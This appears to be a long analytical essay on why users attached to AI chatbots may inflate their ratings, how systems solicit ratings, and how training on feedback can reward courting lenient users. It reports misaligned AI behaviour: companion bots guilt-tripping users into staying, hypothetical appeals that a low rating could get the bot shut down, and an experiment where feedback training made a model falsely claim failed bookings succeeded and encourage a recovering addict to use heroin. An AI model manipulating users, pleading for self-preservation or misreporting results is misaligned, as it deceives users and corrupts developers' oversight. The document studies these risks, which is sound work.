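Tirole's workers offer favours, which can include affection as well as money or jobs, in return for having something covered up. They won't give up more than the cover-up is worth to them, so no worker would give up 11 to hide something worth 10. A bot gives up nothing by being warm, and it can be equally warm to a million users. Its warmth therefore has no natural upper limit like B, and it is hard to say what it would mean for 60% of that warmth to reach the user.

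The number of supervisors therefore matters less than it would with bribes. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing oversight among several regulators can relax the constraints needed to prevent collusion, partly because the regulators compete. Ratings come from many users, but those users don't compete, and the same friendly manner can make all of them more lenient at once.

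The user's affection also comes before the rating. In the standard model, the supervisor sees the evidence and then agrees to misrepresent it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier kind of collusion, in which the agent makes a side payment in advance and the supervisor stops monitoring. The attached user's case is closer to this. She has had months of good company before she gives a rating, and her fondness may have made her read the letter less carefully. If so, she has no low opinion to conceal, and part of what looks like leniency belongs in η. But unlike the supervisor, who agrees to stop monitoring in exchange for the payment, she may never notice that she has stopped checking.

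A worker and an engineer who collude can't enforce their deal in court, so they have to trust each other, and the principal can try to undermine that trust. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues nevertheless assumed that colluders could enforce their side deals perfectly, a simplification that they said gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. An attached user usually makes no promise that needs enforcing. She gives five stars because she wants to, and the bot doesn't need to check that she did. Tirole thought coalitions hold together partly because the agent can monitor the supervisor, but a user's inflated ratings can persist even if the chatbot never has access to them.

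Finally, the user was never hired to supervise anyone. Tirole's engineer is paid to report on the worker, so when she covers for him, she fails at the job she accepted. The owner can also replace her with someone who has no ties to the workers. The user came for help with a letter and owes the developer little beyond, perhaps, not lying when asked. The developer pays her no salary that it could adjust, and replacing her would mean losing a customer. These differences make it harder to borrow remedies from settings where checking is a paid job, such as the reform of environmental audits in India. They also make the user a less suitable target for punishment than a supervisor who takes bribes.

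## Why users rate generously a system they are attached to

In the rating model, each user's leniency was just a number. An attached user, meaning one with an emotional bond to the system, could be lenient for at least four reasons. She may be grateful to it, want to look after it, fear losing it, or want to defend her decision to spend so much time with it.

Some of these reasons don't depend on the user's stake. In the model, a user with no stake has no reason to inflate her rating. That fits someone who gives five stars to save her bot, but someone who gives them as thanks may keep doing so even if nobody reads the ratings, much as passengers thank a bus driver without expecting it to affect his pay.

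Researchers have learned a good deal about how people become attached to chatbots, but much less about how attached people rate them.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), a team at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, report an experiment on attachment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

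Everyone talked to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how much it acted like a friend. They used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of answers, one friendly and one detached, adjusting it until adding it made the friendly answer more likely and subtracting it made the detached answer more likely. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the chatbot. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

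The researchers randomly assigned the versions, each person's topic (personal matters or British politics), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. To measure separation distress, the researchers also asked them once a week how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week.

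| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 points higher, not significant | No significant change in the gap |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Rose, and faster for friendlier versions |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell, and faster for friendlier versions |

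Attachment therefore grew while the chatbot's appeal declined. Participants slowly tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the cold ones, yet they were sadder to leave the friendly ones. By the end, 23% of all participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more develops this pattern. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the study.

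Attachment and appeal both peaked at the 0.5 friendliness setting, and the friendliest version put some people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the median 2025 model scored about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the peak.

The helpfulness ratings are the most relevant to leniency. Participants did not rate the friendly versions as more helpful, as they would have if attachment made people generous about everything. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.9 points lower to 2.3 points higher, so a large effect is unlikely. People seem to have judged the chatbot's usefulness separately from their fondness for it.

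But the researchers did not vary what participants thought their ratings would do to the chatbot. In the model's terms, they varied the system's influence but not the stake. We would expect their result if attached people are never lenient, but also if they are lenient only when they think a rating matters. A thumbs button also differs from these scales because it isn't specifically about helpfulness, so a user can press thumbs-up because she enjoyed the conversation. A later section covers when such a rating is honest.

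### Gratitude

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, one angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes. Its author credited the model with helping them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Someone who feels this way may well think they owe the model at least a thumbs-up.

Users can also become attached to a system that does little to help them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a friendly version did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. Gratitude for real help is therefore unlikely to explain all of their attachment, though they may have been grateful for the company.

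Two findings loosely connect gratitude with ratings. Meta's researchers observed that users tend to give a thumbs-up when they are saying thank you or good night. Thanks and ratings therefore go together in a real product, but this is weak evidence about attachment, because a first-time user may also say thank you. Lee and Choi (2017) studied a chatbot that recommended films. According to the summary in Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), they found that self-disclosure and reciprocity affected users' satisfaction, partly by increasing their trust in the chatbot and their enjoyment of the conversation. Those users may have reported their satisfaction sincerely, in which case reciprocity raised their own assessment rather than making them lenient.

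People are also polite to a machine that asks them about itself, even if they aren't attached to it. The next section covers this politeness.

### Care for a system that seems to suffer

A user may also want to protect the AI system. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains this with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. The theory distinguishes the attachment system, which motivates people to seek comfort when they are distressed, from the caregiving system, which motivates them to comfort others who seem distressed.

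A companion bot can comfort its user and also appear to need comforting, unlike a celebrity or a treasured object that someone might become attached to. De Freitas uses the term "caregiving-system capture" for what happens when an app simulates distress and triggers the user's wish to help. A user who leaves the conversation then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a companion that seems to need her.

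His main evidence is an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One bot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages increased engagement in an experiment with the general public, who may not have been attached to any bot.

De Freitas predicts that these appeals will work better on people whom researchers have first made more attached, for instance through repeated conversations. He also predicts that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users replace human company with it, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it. He tests neither prediction, and neither is about ratings. A natural extension is that an attached user will also give five stars to a bot that seems worried about its score, since this takes less effort than staying for another hour. But a rating, unlike staying,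 helps the bot only if someone acts on it, so this motive should depend heavily on what is at stake for the bot.

To care about the system, a user must also at least half believe that it can suffer. Friendly chatbots appear to encourage this belief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendly version raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100. It also raised their belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points, on a measure that included whether AI feels pain or gets upset when insulted. Most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness a month later, so the change seems to require repeated contact.

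Some users feel responsible for their chatbots, according to earlier research that Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) cite in *Affective AI Safety*. How this affects the ratings they give is unknown.

### Fear of losing it

The clearest evidence that people dread losing a chatbot comes from cases where they lost one. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and bots that used to join in began to answer "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their bot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users could still talk to their companions, but some concluded that they were no longer talking to the same one, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *When AI Companions Disappear*.

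De Freitas and his co-authors compared Reddit posts from before and after this change with posts about the launch of GPT-5. Both events produced a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its return. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be over other technologies, which suggests they anticipated grief and not just annoyance at a worse product.

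GPT-4o was a general assistant, but many of its users reacted in a similar way. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, brought it back for paying users after they objected, and removed it permanently on 13 February 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style of conversation and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, though a post could count towards two reasons. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and has so far checked its reliability only at classifying the reasons, on a sample of 200.

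*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users objected because they had built their work around the model and lost it without notice, so wanting a model back does not prove attachment. The people who post under a campaign's hashtag are also not typical users. By early 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), which put this at about 100,000 people.

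One would expect people in these circumstances to use ratings to save a model. A limited search found no documented call for users to do this for GPT-4o, and De Freitas mentions none in his account of Replika. Wu's classification has a category for petitions and other coordinated action but none for ratings, so a few such calls could have gone unnoticed among the thousands of posts in that category.

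Users may have had little reason to think that ratings would help. In a Reddit comment copied to the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back and wrote that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Users who believed him and wanted to keep the model had a reason to use it as much as possible, however they rated it. Usage would then partly reflect their wish to keep the model, just as inflated ratings would. If a company announced instead that ratings would decide how long it supported a model, attached users would have an obvious reason to inflate them.

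Whether users believe a loss can be undone seems to matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of companion users, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying repeatedly to fix it. They resemble users with a high stake in the rating model, because they think their actions can still bring the companion back. The opposite may have been true in China, where new rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026 and several providers restricted or withdrew the agents their users had created. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,000 comments and replies. Users shared ways to save and rebuild their companions, and argued over whether the regulators or the companies were responsible. Users who blame the regulators have little to gain from rating the company's bot highly.

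Fear of loss can also make ratings too low. A user who wants the old model back can mark down its replacement, which helps the old model in a comparison as much as rating it generously would. Some complaints about GPT-5 may have had this motive, but others were about its reasoning, and it is hard to tell from a low rating which complaint prompted it.

### Defending one's own choice

An attached user has usually spent a lot of time with her chatbot and may have told other people about it. Admitting that it wrote a poor letter may feel like admitting that she wasted that time, or that the people who laughed at her were right.

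GPT-4o's users had some reason to feel defensive. OpenAI had the model write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5, and one of the company's technical staff publicly hoped that it would die soon. Wu found 3,563 posts objecting to stigma, such as users being called addicted or delusional. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, about 56% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, compared with 37% of all posts that gave a reason. Attached users may be more invested in their choice, or critics may have mostly mocked attached users, who then answered them.

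There seems to be no evidence that users' desire to defend their own judgement affects how they rate a chatbot. This motive also fits the definition of leniency poorly, because the user inflates the rating for her own sake and not for the system's. She may convince herself that the letter is good, and then she is no longer misreporting. Telling her that nobody reads the ratings or stopping the bot's appeals probably wouldn't change her mind.

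### Whether attachment itself raises ratings

No published study appears to isolate the effect of attachment on ratings. To do so, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group of people more attached to the system than the rest, then ask everyone to rate the same piece of work. They would also have to vary what people believed their ratings would do, because two of the four motives depend on that belief.

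Kirk and colleagues come closest, but their steering vector affected sycophancy as well as attachment. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than they used in the month-long trial. If the friendly versions had received higher ratings for helpfulness, flattery could have been the cause.

A more recent trial suggests that making a chatbot more personal does not always make users more favourable to it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and the control group's had neither. Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. Afterwards, the memory group was also less inclined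 than the control group to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots. These differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple tests. The questions were also about what is acceptable for people in general, which is different from rating one's own chatbot.

In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and also rated it as more competent and more useful. They may have become more lenient, but they may also have learned to use the chatbot better, or felt closer to it because it was useful. Akbulut and colleagues do not claim to know which change caused which.

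Some companionable behaviour lowers ratings. In an American sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that such behaviour had no significant effect on men's ratings but made women like and trust the chatbots less. Claims about having a relationship with the user were among the behaviours that consistently lowered ratings. These findings concern reactions to a companionable manner, not ratings of a companion people have grown fond of. Frequent AI users gave higher ratings on every measure, but they may use AI often because they think well of it.

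Even a strong correlation between attachment and high ratings could reflect the user more than the bot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Users' views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, and the two began to converge from the third week. A user who rates her companion generously might therefore rate a generic chatbot almost as generously, even if it had given her no particular reason to.

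## When the system asks for a good rating

Solicitation is an open or hinted request for a good rating. Most users rarely give ratings, and a user who is fond of the system can inflate its ratings only if she gives one. Asking for ratings can therefore affect who rates as well as what score they give, and either effect can raise the average. A neutral request for feedback isn't solicitation in this sense, but it can have some of the same effects.

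### Five kinds of request

| Request | Example | Effect on who rates | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "How was this answer?" | More people rate | Small, unless people are polite to whoever asks |
| Timed after a success | The same question, just after the system fixes a bug | More satisfied people rate | None on any single rating |
| For a high score | "I'm hoping for five stars" | Probably more people rate | Up for some users, perhaps down for others |
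| Appeal to the system's fate | "A low rating may get me shut down" | More people who care about the system rate | Up for those people |
| Reward | A discount | More people rate | Up if only a high rating earns the discount |

A neutral request can make ratings more accurate, because people who rate without being asked may be unusually pleased or annoyed. But even a polite question can change the opinion it asks about. In a field experiment described in *Mere Measurement Plus*, customers whose survey began by asking what had gone well with their purchase spent 8.25% more over the next year than customers whose survey lacked that question. The experiment measured spending, not ratings, but a chatbot that asks "What did you like about this answer?" just before showing the stars might improve the user's honest opinion of the answer. In the rating model, that would increase η, the part of the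 inflation that the user sincerely believes.

An assistant can raise its average rating by choosing when to ask, even if no user changes their rating. Suppose a coding assistant completes 100 sessions, of which 60 merit four stars and 40 merit two. If one user in ten leaves a rating regardless of the outcome, the average is 3.2. If the assistant asks for a rating only after the good sessions, and this raises the response rate for those sessions to three in ten, the developer receives 18 fours and 4 twos, which average about 3.6. This isn't collusion, because every user has reported honestly. But a developer who treats 3.6 as the average for all sessions will overestimate the assistant.

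Shops can get a similar effect by asking customers to leave a review if they loved the product. In an interview published by Lehigh University (2022), the researcher Koukova pointed out that companies keep using such conditional requests, which implies that they expect more positive reviews or fewer negative ones, though they could be wrong.

The effect of asking directly for a high score is harder to predict. Service workers often ask for one because many companies reward or punish them based on customers' ratings. Jones, Taylor and Reynolds (2014) studied the practice in *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, drawing on psychological reactance, the theory that people push back when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. Dawn (2014) reports that participants who imagined a salesperson asking them for a positive evaluation rated their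 satisfaction at 6.82 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.23 for those who imagined no request.

These results don't show that asking for a good rating backfires, because the participants only imagined the salesperson and reported their satisfaction to researchers, who had nothing to lose from a low score. A real customer might like the service less because of the request and still give the salesperson top marks. The rating model allows for this. The user from the worked example gives 3.2 stars when the system makes no request. If a request lowers her own assessment by 0.2 but adds 0.5 to her leniency, she gives 3.5 stars despite thinking less of the work. *Marketer requests for positive post-purchase satisfaction evaluations* (Jones and Taylor, 2018) examines real purchases, but it draws on interviews with only 11 consumers, too few to show which reaction is typical.

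Unlike a request for five stars, an appeal about the system's fate can increase the user's stake. Suppose the same user has a leniency of 0.7 and an honest opinion of 3.3, but her stake is only 0.4 because she thinks ratings hardly matter. She gives about 3.6. If the system then convinces her that a low rating could get it shut down, her stake rises to 1 and she gives 4.0, even though she likes it no more than before. The appeal may also persuade fond users who normally skip the rating box to use it, which would raise the average further.

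Rewards can work on people who don't care about the system. In the model, giving five stars to three-star work causes the user (c/2)(5 − 3)² units of discomfort, which is 2 when c is 1. She will do it if the discount is worth more to her than that discomfort. Giving five stars to four-star work causes only half a unit, so a much smaller discount is enough. Convincing her that ratings have no effect on the system would not stop her, because she is doing it for the discount. If the company gives the discount for any rating, she has no such reason to exaggerate, though she may feel grateful.

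### Requests written by companies and requests produced by models

When a chat window asks for a rating, the developer may have written the question or instructed the model to ask. The model may also have asked without instruction, perhaps because training rewarded similar remarks. A developer who relies on the ratings can allow for the effect of a question it wrote, but may never notice what a model writes in millions of private conversations. It is also easier to delete a scripted question than to stop a model from finding new ways to ask.

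The clearest examples are scripted questions, such as "How is Claude doing this session?", which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes shows users. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating unless the user agrees to a separate request to share the session's transcript, and it cannot train its models on either the ratings or those transcripts. A generous rating therefore doesn't directly train the next model, although Anthropic treats the ratings as a measure of satisfaction. Users can turn the survey off.

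The Alexa Prize was a competition in which Amazon invited university teams to build "socialbots", programs that chat with users of its voice assistant, Alexa. The goal was to hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least four out of five. Users heard a short message about the competition before talking to a bot, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020). Afterwards, they could answer the question "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" aloud with a number from one to five, but only some did. The question was neutral, but the introduction may have given users a stake by telling them the bot was competing.

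The teams also wrote their own dialogue. *Personal Questions Improve SocialBot Performance in the Alexa Prize* (2023) reports that users of a bot called Athena were willing to give very informative feedback when invited. In A/B tests with live users, asking people for personal opinions led to longer conversations that users thought were better. These questions don't mention ratings. Users were rating the conversation, and being asked for your opinion is part of a good one, so this looks like an improvement in the work rather than manipulation.

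Companion apps provide the closest examples of a system appealing to its own fate, but the messages in De Freitas's audit were about leaving, not ratings. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes six tactics. Some bots mentioned a selfie the user hadn't seen, asked whether the user was going somewhere, or ignored the farewell. Others implied that leaving would hurt them, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The article covers six companies, five of which used such tactics. De Freitas's later account mentions only those five. Users can't tell from one of these messages whether a company scripted it or a model learned it.

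A limited search found no documented case of a chatbot asking users for a high rating without its company telling it to. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the conversations are private and a hint may be hard to recognise. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) studied something similar in *But what is your honest answer?* They instructed a small language model to give 13 kinds of manipulative answers. In one kind, "Assistant Self-Interest", the model subtly recommended AI help as the best solution. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment can't show how often models promote themselves unprompted.

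It does show how hard subtle manipulation is to identify. For the nine kinds that the researchers kept, people usually ranked the instructed answer as more manipulative than the ordinary one. But when they ranked three versions of an answer, their agreement on individual items was only 0.23, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that lopsided rankings can lower this number even when people often agree. A developer who asked reviewers to flag every hint about ratings would probably face many disputed cases, such as a bot that mentions how happy a previous user's praise made it.

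### Being polite to the machine that asks

Claude Code's survey appears in the program that has just done the work, and Alexa's question comes from the device that has just been chatting. People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether this courtesy extends to machines. Their study became one of the classic experiments behind the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers.

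The participants were Stanford undergraduates, about ten in each of three groups. A computer tutored them with 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much they knew about each. It told them it chose the facts to suit them, but everyone got the same ones. It then gave them a 12-question multiple-choice test and told everyone that they had answered the same eight questions correctly.

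As the computer went through the answers, it praised its own performance, telling participants that it had provided very useful facts for a question and had therefore done extremely well. This made clear to participants what a polite answer would be. They then rated the tutoring and the scoring on adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". One group gave their ratings on the same computer, another on an identical computer in a different room, and the third on paper.

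The group that used the same computer gave higher ratings than the other two, and its members' answers were more alike. Researchers took this as a further sign of politeness, because people who tell white lies tend to give similar answers. Nass and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the experiment with 30 more people, using computers that spoke. Participants in this line of research insisted that they had not been polite. If they were right about what they were thinking, their behaviour doesn't quite count as misreporting, because they may not have noticed any gap between their opinion and their rating.

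Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire.

| Mean rating | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, about 10 people per group | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication, 74 and 58 people | 5.7 | 5.7 |

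The groups' answers also varied by about the same amount. By a rough calculation, the original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a social psychology experiment. Heyselaar's data rule out an effect that large but are consistent with a politeness effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation. An effect that small could still decide an A/B test if only one version of a chatbot asked for its own ratings.

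Her main explanation is that the original effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s, even students who used computers every day mostly wrote documents and email, and few had used a computer that praised anyone. She thinks people are now used to desktop computers and will eventually get used to chatbots too, and then stop responding to them socially.

The comparison with chatbots is uncertain, however, because both experiments deliberately avoided making the computer seem like a person. It called itself "this computer" and never "I", used no one's name and expressed no emotions. Companion bots do the opposite, often for months. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people tired of a friendly chatbot over four weeks, as the novelty explanation predicts, but they also became sadder to leave it. Users who lose interest in a system may therefore be no less reluctant to hurt it.

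Heyselaar also suggests participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected. If they thought the tutoring computer received what they typed in the other room, they may have been equally polite in both rooms. The averages fit this idea, since the same-computer rating barely changed between the two experiments and the different-computer rating rose by more than a point. But the experiments tested different people in different countries, decades apart, so comparing the averages doesn't prove much. Heyselaar did not measure whether participants believed the computers were connected. For chatbots, the assumption would often be correct, because a rating given on a separate web page can reach the same company and affect the same system.

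Her participants were also young, with an average age of just under 23. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect among people aged 18 to 29 but found one among older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51, who are roughly the same generation as the original Stanford students. Politeness to computers may therefore have faded less within that generation than the replication alone suggests. The paper attributes the difference to young people's familiarity with social cues from computers, but people may also become more polite as they get older. Comparing age groups at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

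There is some evidence of a generational difference with language models too. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults a simulated language model that used either text alone or text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants aged 18 to 26 were consistently less inclined than older participants to see it as humanlike. The experiment didn't test whether they would give it a higher rating if it asked for one.

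In Germany, researchers tried the tutoring experiment on smartphones with 108 volunteers. After a phone had taught them about Canada and praised its own performance, the volunteers rated it on that phone, on another phone from the laboratory, or on their own phone. Ratings on the two laboratory phones were about the same, so the researchers did not reproduce the original effect. But volunteers who used their own phone gave lower ratings than those who used the phone that had taught them.

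The lower ratings came mainly from people who felt close to their own phone. They gave the tutoring phone 5.6 out of 10, compared with 7.4 from people who felt less close to theirs and 7.9 from people who answered on the tutoring phone itself. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people would avoid offending their own phone by praising a rival. Alternatively, people may feel more comfortable being honest on a familiar device. The group that felt close to their phone had only 17 people, so the result needs repeating. If loyalty is the reason, a user attached to one chatbot might rate another unfairly low, especially if her own chatbot asks for her opinion.

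No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current language model, though the search was not thorough. A repeat would be fairly easy to run. A chatbot could draft the same letter for everyone and praise its own draft, and then either the chatbot or an unrelated survey company could ask for a rating. Researchers would also have to tell participants who would see their answers, to avoid the problem Heyselaar identified with connected computers.

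### What the rules allow

In the Alexa Prize, money depended on users' ratings. The two bots with the highest average rating over the last 14 days of the semifinals went through to the final, where the winning team received $250,000. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules*, for the contest that ended in 2023, prohibited teams from paying for ratings, trading them, generating them automatically or offering the public "prizes or other inducements". Teams also could not rate any of the bots. Users learned which team's bot they had talked to only after rating it, if at all, which made it harder for friends and relatives to help a team.

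The list of prohibited methods does not mention bots that ask for five stars, but it ends with a general ban on "fraudulent or inappropriate means". Amazon could interpret that ban as it liked, so a team whose bot begged for a high score would have taken a risk. Amazon could also ignore ratings that would damage the integrity of the results, and count only a limited number from any one user. That limit would have reduced the influence of a user who rated the same bot many times, but not the combined influence of many users who each gave it one high rating out of sympathy.

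Apple restricts how developers ask for App Store ratings. They have to use Apple's standard prompt, which has the same neutral wording for every app and appears at most three times a year for each app. They also can't require people to rate an app before using it. But Apple advises developers to ask once people have shown some engagement, for instance by completing a game level or an important task, which encourages asking after a success. The rules cover an app's rating in the store, so they probably don't apply to a companion bot that pleads for a thumbs-up on its last message.

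In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from offering incentives for reviews that express a particular sentiment. The rule applies even if the business only implies this condition, and it covers star ratings without text. Offering a discount for a five-star rating in an app store would therefore break the rule, but offering one for a thumbs-up inside a chatbot probably wouldn't, because the rule covers reviews that appear on a site or platform for others to see. The rule would be hard to apply in either case if the bot offered only thanks.

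Since April 2025, the United Kingdom has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A fake review claims to reflect a genuine experience but doesn't. A user who is attached to a bot and gives its three-star letter five stars has really used the bot, and nobody has paid her. She has exaggerated her opinion, but it would be hard to call her review fake.

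These laws were designed to protect customers who read reviews, but reporter–system collusion often misleads the developer, who sees ratings that nobody else does. Developers can set rules for their own products, and some have published guidelines on how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should not be sycophantic, or pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as goals of their own. A model that begged users for five stars to save it would therefore violate both companies' guidelines.

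It is less clear how they apply to a mild remark such as "A thumbs-up helps me improve." This isn't flattery, and it may well be true. Google's *feedback controls*, a guide for people who design AI products, recommends telling users what their feedback is for, how it benefits them and when it will improve their experience. This is good practice for consent and may encourage useful feedback, but it also tells users how much their ratings matter. That is harmless for most people, though a user who is fond of the system learns that she can help it by rating generously. The designer could reduce this problem by explaining that honest ratings are the useful ones, or by keeping the ratings out of training, as Anthropic does with its Claude Code survey.

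Guidelines also can't ensure that a model follows them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, even though the company's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy.

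## How training on ratings rewards systems that court lenient users

A chatbot can learn to court lenient users without anyone intending it, because training makes a system repeat whatever earned good ratings. The process starts with chance variation in its replies. If a hundred users ask a companion bot for the same kind of letter, it might write 99 plain drafts and add "I do love our evenings together" to the end of the other one.

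Suppose the system's users are fond of it and, out of kindness, press thumbs-up on 30% of drafts with the affectionate remark but only 10% of plain drafts. The developer, who only wants better letters, trains the next version to imitate the drafts that got a thumbs-up. The remark appears in 1% of all drafts but in about 3% of the approved ones, so the next version makes it about 3% of the time. If this happens again each round, the figure rises to 8%, 21%, 45% and, after five rounds, 71%.

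Real training is more complicated, but it often selects answers in a similar way. At Meta, Han and colleagues had their model write four answers to each prompt, scored them with reward models, and used the highest-scoring answer to update the model.

The remark would not spread if most users disliked it and the bot treated everyone alike. Suppose only 2% of users are fond of the bot, and the other 98% press thumbs-up on 8% of the drafts that contain the remark. Overall, those drafts get a thumbs-up 8.4% of the time, compared with 10% for plain drafts, so training gradually removes the remark.

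But a language model can respond differently to different users. Its reply depends on the conversation and often on memory, a stored summary of what the user said before. If fond users write differently, such as by wishing the bot good night, training can lead the model to make the remark more often with them and less often with everyone else. A small group of lenient users can then shape how the system behaves towards them, even if most users prefer something else.

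### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues, whose experiment produced the false flight booking, tested in four kinds of conversation whether training on user feedback works this way.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit or impulse | Encourage it | 4.3 → 8.6 |
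| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Political-questions | Hints at an opinion and asks for the chatbot's | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 6.8 → 9.6 |

All the users were simulated. One language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another took the user's perspective and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The new version talked to new users, and the cycle continued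 until ratings stopped rising.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most settings it behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and its behavior became more extreme. One simulated user was a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose and was nervous about a critic's visit. The trained model told him that a small hit was a great idea. It also told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of medication wouldn't make much difference.

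As in the example of the letters, the chatbot found these tactics by varying its replies at random, and training kept the ones that users liked. The researchers got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Some habits carried over to new settings. A model trained only on action-advice began lying about bookings, and its average rating for booking-assistance rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

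It is less clear how far the trained models planned this. When the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning, some of it looked like deliberate manipulation, but mostly the models justified whatever training had rewarded. In an example from Carroll, the model reasoned that it had a duty as a therapist to help a user feel worthy and hopeful and that methamphetamine was the key to this, and it planned to leave out the drawbacks.

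### When one user in fifty is exploitable

In the first therapy-talk experiment, every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Real users vary more, so the researchers added a second type who preferred sensible advice. They called the first type "gameable", meaning that a system can get good feedback from them by acting harmfully. The chatbot was given a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

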